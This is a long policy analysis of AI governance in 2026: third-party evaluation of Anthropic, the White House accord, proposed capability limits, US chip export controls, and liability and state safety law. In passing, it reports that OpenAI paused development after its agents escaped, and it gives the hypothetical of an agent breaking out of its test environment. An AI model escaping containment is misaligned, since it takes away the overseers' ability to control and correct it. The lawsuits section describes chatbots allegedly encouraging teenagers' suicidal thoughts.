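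Critics doubt that this amounts to independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a building some of those employees also use. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

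METR's November assessment supports part of this criticism because Anthropic could remove evidence from it, though METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR also published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for slower progress. METR can usefully embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot stop a training run. In the game above, METR is therefore more like an inspector who tells the rival what it has found than a regulator who can impose a penalty. Such an inspector can be enough if both companies want to slow down, but not if one would rather race.

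The government answered with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

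The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because each developer chooses its own auditor.

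OpenAI has also proposed limits on capabilities. Pachocki called for industry-wide limits in late November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

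They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to each correct next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. One advantage is that companies can compare a single number on the same text. But perplexity measures only prediction, so it may miss much of what makes models capable, and a company could stay within a limit by training a model to predict the test text badly. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can add abilities without improving its perplexity.

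Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The promises and requests stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Promise or request | Position |
|---|---|
| US support for international pacing tools | The US and China agreed to share information on AI dangers; Trump opposes slowing |
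| Evaluators inside Anthropic | METR has access and has published an assessment |
| Internal safety team, outside auditor and plan for technical controls at all six companies | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum standards for those controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Review by an independent board committee | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |
| Shared limits on capability | Proposed, with no first limit and no enforcement |

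### How much the letter changed

The July signatories asked the government to support pacing tools, and it has not done so. The agreement with China comes closest, since it is at least an international effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline helps governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't let anyone control the speed of development.

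Companies changed more than the government did, but the letter's part in this is unproven. Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack, and did not credit the letter or any resignation. His explanation isn't conclusive, since a chief executive may prefer to say that events persuaded him rather than his staff, but the dates are consistent with it. Earlier in 2026 he had argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. By June he was urging governments to activate their "slow and rickety policy apparatus", and in July he signed the letter. At least part of his change of mind must have come before the letter, so his signature may have been a result of that change.

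Coxon resigned only four days before the September essay, so he probably affected its timing at most.

The letter influenced how people talked about the problem. Amodei took his title from it and linked to it when he stated his goal. OpenAI titled its account of the second pause "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities". The shared word was a modest achievement, but it helped people discuss options between racing and stopping completely. The official endorsements in July may also have made it easier for Altman to support a rival's plan in September.

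OpenAI would almost certainly have paused even without the letter, because its agents had escaped. Anthropic would probably have let METR in eventually, since METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The letter may have brought these commitments forward by a few months and made them harder to drop quietly.

Amodei believes workers also influence safety through the jobs they turn down. He asks each recruit who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they rejected why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This would be a quiet and fairly effective kind of refusal, because companies compete for the same people. However, he gives no figures, and the story makes his own company look good.

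### The case against slowing

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, even a one-year delay could lead to many preventable deaths. He argues, however, that an additional year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large that risk is and whether researchers would use the time well, and nobody can measure either with any confidence.

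A pause could also achieve less than its supporters expect. Critics of the March 2023 letter argued that companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, then catch up quickly when it ended. This argument is much stronger against a six-month halt to large training runs than against Amodei's version of pacing, in which a company takes as long as it needs to make a model safe.

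Foreign competition is a harder problem. If the United States slowed and China did not, the United States might lose its lead without making the world any safer. Trump relied on this argument in his reply to reporters. But a country with a large lead can give some of it up and still be ahead. Export controls on chips might preserve the lead for longer, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement with China. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

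People who want AI to slow down may still object to letting the companies decide how. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. A limit on everyone's progress could protect the leader's position. OpenAI accepts in its statement that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power, and an agreement among a few large companies would weaken that protection. Karpf wants governments to regulate the industry instead. That would also deal with the antitrust problem and bind companies that never signed a letter, but in 2026 it required the agreement of an administration that had just told the companies to press ahead.

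## Export controls on AI chips

The chip controls that Amodei wants to keep began in October 2022. They are the largest real-world use of compute governance, which means influencing AI by deciding who gets computing power. They apply to particular countries, mainly China, and American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. Some pacing proposals, by contrast, would limit compute for every frontier developer.

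### Why chips are easier to control than people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are a good target for governments because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies make them. Haydn Belfield, one of its lead authors, had explained in 2020 why AI workers were winning concessions from their employers.

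Large collections of chips are detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Most are easy to find on satellite images. But some could be underground, and inspectors can't tell what a data centre's owner is training there just by finding it.

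Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, since anyone with a copy can make more. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, so a rule can set a numerical limit. Because a handful of companies dominate several steps of production, a government needs to supervise only a few firms.

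Skilled people are harder for governments to control than chips, because their ability is hard to measure and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to them. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers can influence AI by withholding their talent, as in the Maven protest. But a company that loses staff can raise pay to attract others, while a buyer cut off from the most advanced chipmaking machines can't get them elsewhere at any price, because only one company sells them.

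### From lithography machines to data centres

That seller is ASML, a Dutch company. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on silicon using light of a very short wavelength. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs by Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins processor and memory in one package, and other firms build the packages into servers for data centres.

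Most AI developers rent the chips they use from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. Controls on shipping chips therefore don't automatically stop someone from using them through the cloud.

ASML and TSMC are foreign companies, but both depend on American technology. The US government can restrict some of their exports through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American tools or software. The US also needs help from allies. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some less advanced chipmaking equipment.

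### The first rules and Nvidia's response

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell the most capable AI chips to China. It also restricted the equipment and software that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories, and equipment makers quickly withdrew staff. The US government had in effect ordered all American engineers to refuse this work.

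The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated quickly but exchanged data more slowly, so Chinese companies could buy them legally. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and made total processing performance (TPP) its main measure. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H800 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo,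 wherever they operate. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

A week before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule on "AI diffusion" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies could have bought freely, most other countries would have had quotas, and China would have remained cut off. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some of the most powerful models. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it.

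### The reversals over the H20 and H200

Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to fall just below the 2023 limits. It was slow at calculation but had fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell. The government reversed this decision in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

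In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, set the conditions for such exports. For each product, a seller's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

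| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then under licence, with sales resuming that summer |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Licences normally refused until January 2026, then considered case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Licences normally refused |

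The cap of one-half is generous, since a company that ships two million chips to American customers can ship another million to China, a third of the combined total. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that government documents show approvals for very large sales to Chinese companies.

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps developers there dependent on American technology and takes business away from Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. Some researchers had a similar worry about the first controls, in October 2022, because the United States would have more influence over a country that still relied on its supply chain. But China was already trying to become independent before then, so it could buy H200s to train competitive models now and still switch to Huawei as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough.

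### Renting chips abroad

For four years, Chinese companies that could not import H100s could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Researchers, including Lennart Heim, pointed out this loophole in 2023 and proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are. BIS closed much of the loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The limit applies to a group of data centres if they share work as one system. It also applies if an operator takes on Chinese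 customers after the chips arrive.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total about 32 million TPP, almost three times the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on them in roughly two months, so a data centre just under the limit could do the same training in about five months. The rule therefore makes it hard to train frontier models abroad, but still allows smaller experiments and the running of finished models.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

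### The people who designed the controls and the companies that oppose them

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the strategy three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked on the controls at the National Security Council, and Alan Estevez ran BIS.

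Khan had worked at a Georgetown University think tank, where he helped explain how AI chips work and how few places can make them. Ben Buchanan, who popularised the idea that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, also moved from Georgetown to the White House. A few specialists thus helped shape a policy that affected every Chinese AI developer, while Alex Turner could not get Google to consider a review board. But the specialists were pushing in a direction their president already favoured, whereas Turner was asking Google's managers to give up business they wanted.

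BIS (2026) announced that the latest rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though BIS still has to enforce it. Agencies do not usually attribute their own rules to other departments, and BIS gave no reason for doing so.

Chip companies have campaigned hardest for looser controls. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften chip provisions in the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Nvidia's influence and asked Trump to keep its chief executive, Jensen Huang, away from negotiations.

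Congress had moved in the opposite direction in July 2026, when lawmakers added three measures to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's angry response. The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The Chip Security Act would have sellers verify where their chips are, to make smuggling easier to detect. The Match Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

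On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures proposed for the annual defence bill for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months. H200 sales could continue case by case. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, though it had not passed this one as of early December. A statute would be harder for Nvidia to undo by persuading the president.

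### What Chinese developers are short of

Several Chinese developers have said they lack compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged in a technical report that its V3.2 model had narrower world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute and left little for research. Companies might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model, but they also have investors to reassure, so these admissions deserve some weight.

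The most specific evidence on the November rule comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites people familiar with Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. They said the company usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

Releasing models less often would increase a company's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose each model is three months behind the frontier when it is released. With six months between releases, the lag grows to nine months before the next model arrives, for an average of six. With a year between releases, it grows to 15 months, for an average of nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives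 nine months as the possible upper end of the lag. These are forecasts, and the rule was only about two weeks old in early December.

### Why the lag is hard to attribute

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone could download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI puts the average lag of such open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a set of charts based on a public index, shows that the lag shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

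Chinese models seemed to catch up while the controls were in force, but this does not show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close those models would have been with unlimited chips. Public benchmarks may also overstate their performance. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

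The controls do not explain all of the remaining lag. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it wants. Money, talent and priorities evidently matter too. American developers also led before the controls began in October 2022.

Distillation, or training a model on answers from a more capable one, makes attribution harder still. It can save a great deal of compute and research, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at preventing it. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of those safeguards, one person told The Business Times. The remote-access rule can hardly explain a delay that began before it took effect, although the same person said the rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S.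 Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the U.S. government and American AI companies. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, it will be difficult to tell how much each contributed.

### Smuggling, stockpiles and domestic chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would make almost 70 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

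Nvidia chief Jensen Huang answered questions from members of Congress for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. A senior Democrat said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Lawmakers want to see what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm that investigators suspected of routing chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* notes that prosecutors have announced no charges and that much of the story comes from unnamed officials.

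Companies can also stockpile supplies before a rule takes effect. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that Chinese firms amassed chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of expected controls. Chipmaking machines can keep producing new chips for years, while stockpiled chips lose value as faster ones appear.

In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that a Chinese factory had made without EUV lithography. Making AI processors in quantity is much harder. The head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. Export controls probably made it harder for Huawei to supply Chinese companies, but they also gave those companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, which may remain after its supply problems ease.

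### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If the compute needed to train a given model fell at the same rate, a fixed limit on compute would soon stop restricting that model's training.

Take a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today, the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government. A data centre at the limit of 12,000,000 TPP can perform 12,000,000 ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion, 16-bit operations a second. At a realistic 40% of full speed, it performs about 9.5 × 10^24 a year and would need more than ten years to train the model. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the training time after *t* years is

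10.6 years ÷ *r*^*t*.

| Years from now | Training time if *r* = 13 | Training time if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 23 days | 14 months |
| 3 | 2 days | 5 months |

The middle column probably understates the limit's effect. Epoch AI measured the cost of getting a given score from a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut prices. Small models that match an older large one have also often been trained using a large one. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the gain from better training methods alone was closer to threefold a year. Even at that rate, a limit that puts a model out of reach today would delay it by only two or three years.

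BIS can lower the limit, but it would eventually be policing ordinary business computing. This is a serious problem if the goal is to keep a specific dangerous capability away from everyone. It matters less for Sullivan's goal of keeping a lead, because more efficient training also helps the country with more chips.

### Who builds AI, and how fast

The controls were meant to change which country leads in AI. They do little to slow the field as a whole, because TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and those that don't go to China have buyers elsewhere. The January 2026 conditions make this aim explicit by requiring exporters to show that sales to China will not take factory capacity away from American customers.

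The same thing may be happening with rented chips. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times reported that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300, a recent Blackwell chip, had fallen 7% since the end of October. Other causes may have contributed, but cheaper rentals would help the remaining developers move faster.

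The controls could still help to slow AI if American companies spent some of their lead on safety, but Trump opposes slowing down.

### The five questions

1. **What did the officials demand?** They asked Chinese developers for nothing. They wanted to deny China the chips for advanced military and commercial AI and to keep the American lead as large as possible.

2. **What changed?** Nvidia stopped selling its best chips to China and redesigned others three times to fit the rules. Chinese developers had to rent, smuggle, economise or use slower chips. No employee protest has altered the conduct of so many companies.

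3. **Would it have changed anyway?** Nvidia would certainly have kept selling, as its redesigns and lobbying show. Some controls were likely under any president, since the first Trump administration had already restricted Huawei. The effect on Chinese models is much less certain. The developers' own accounts make it very likely that the controls slowed them, but the evidence does not support a figure in months.

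4. **Did the work move elsewhere?** Some Chinese training moved to data centres in South-East Asia, which is why BIS wrote the November rule. Production of AI chips in China also grew, though Huawei could not replace everything Nvidia had stopped selling.

5. **How long did the change last?** The basic restriction has survived for four years under presidents of both parties, which is longer than most concessions to employees. Its level has not been stable. The H200s that Chinese companies may now buy are about three times as fast as the A100, the chip that the first rule kept from them. The diffusion rule's main requirements never took effect at all.

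## Liability and safety law

Chip controls mostly hold back developers in China and leave American companies free to build whatever they can afford. Liability affects American companies directly by making carelessness expensive. Several states have added safety laws that rely more on disclosure and fines.

### How liability is meant to work

Suppose a developer can take a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 3% to 2%. If the developer would have to pay for all of the harm, the precaution saves it $100 million on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much. If it has only $2 billion to lose, victims can't collect more than that, and the precaution saves it only $20 million on average. It would then have no financial reason to spend $50 million on the precaution, even though doing so would prevent $100 million of harm on average.

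Victims also have to win in court. In an ordinary negligence case they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Both are difficult with AI. Nobody can fully trace why a large model produced a particular output, and a criminal who planned a cyberattack with one company's model might have managed with another's. If *Δp* is the cut in the chance of harm, *w* the chance that victims win, *H* the harm and *A* the most the company can pay, the precaution is worth

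*Δp* × *w* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

| What the developer can pay | Victims always win | Victims win one case in four |
|---|---|---|
| The full $10 billion | $100 million | $25 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $5 million |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A company would then have to pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful. Victims would still have to prove causation, but they would no longer need to identify a precaution the company should have taken. This would give the company a reason to look for safeguards that nobody yet expects of it, and to consider whether to release the model at all.

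### Harms too large for any company to pay

Strict liability does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because a company that expects to go bankrupt loses nothing more if the disaster is worse. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, a round figure somewhat below the ones US agencies use, the harm comes to $10 trillion. Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, could pay less than a fifth of that.

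In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $500 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. If a court added $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the company would expect to pay 1% of that, which is also $1 billion.

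One difficulty is that the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Another is that a jury would have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure, and AI experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the right award would be $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

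Another objection is that companies would learn to avoid small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, which would remove useful warnings. Weil accepts this in the discussion under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set punitive damages for an accident according to how much the precautions against it also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer would then pay far more for an agent that breaks out of its test environment than for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. This is sensible, but the court would have to make yet another estimate.

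Insurers could make some of these estimates before any harm occurs. Weil has since proposed that developers carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Because insurers would have to pay for the harm, they have reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. If they can't tell which developers are careful, though, insurance gives developers less reason to take care, because they no longer bear the loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only 3% of the $10 billion harm.

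Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. In his reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil says liability's main advantage is that it directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Weil is right that companies know more than officials about which precautions work. But his scheme depends on a costly accident happening before the catastrophe, while a regulator can act before either, which ordinary courts can rarely do. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (September 2026), lawyers doubted that anyone could sue over an existential threat before disaster strikes.

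### The chatbot lawsuits

The cases that have reached court concern harm to individuals. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

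In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The case was unresolved at the start of 2026.

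Both companies changed their products. About five weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which the Raines had asked the court to order. In October 2025 it retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from clinicians, and said unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental distress had fallen by 65% to 80%. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November.

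Regulators and lawmakers also put pressure on the companies. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its ban. But by then it had been defending Garcia's lawsuit for a year, and that lawsuit was a large part of why regulators were asking. The companies would probably have added some protections without the lawsuits, but later.

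### Anthropic's settlement over pirated books

The largest known payment by an AI developer settled a copyright lawsuit, not a safety claim. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the author's consent. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

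The settlement penalised Anthropic for how it got the books, but left open whether other developers may train on copyrighted work. Another California judge also ruled for an AI company that June, but said that such copying would often be illegal. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

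Alsup's ruling also contains some of the best evidence that fear of liability has changed frontier training. It quotes internal evidence that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the authors sued, the company hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, and it went on to buy and scan millions of printed books. The prospect of a lawsuit thus changed where a frontier developer got its data but didn't lead it to train less.

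### SB 1047 and the staff who supported it

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was an attempt to make AI developers answer for harms that had not happened yet and would be much larger than copyright infringement. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024), the bill required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and developers would have needed a way to switch a model off.

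The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, those limits are $100 million and $300 million. Earlier drafts also let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before anyone was hurt.

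Anthropic objected to that power and asked legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", in a letter quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. Wiener dropped most of the early enforcement and a proposed new regulator. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The amendment moved the bill towards liability after the fact, which works least well for very large harms because a company that has just caused a catastrophe may have little money left to pay damages.

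OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee replied that they were disappointed but not surprised.

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. They wrote that powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. Many were publicly contradicting their employers, but they had no bargaining power over Newsom.

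Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He then appointed a group of academics and other experts to recommend an alternative. Their advice led to SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed. Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

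### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

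New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now copies much of SB 53 word for word.

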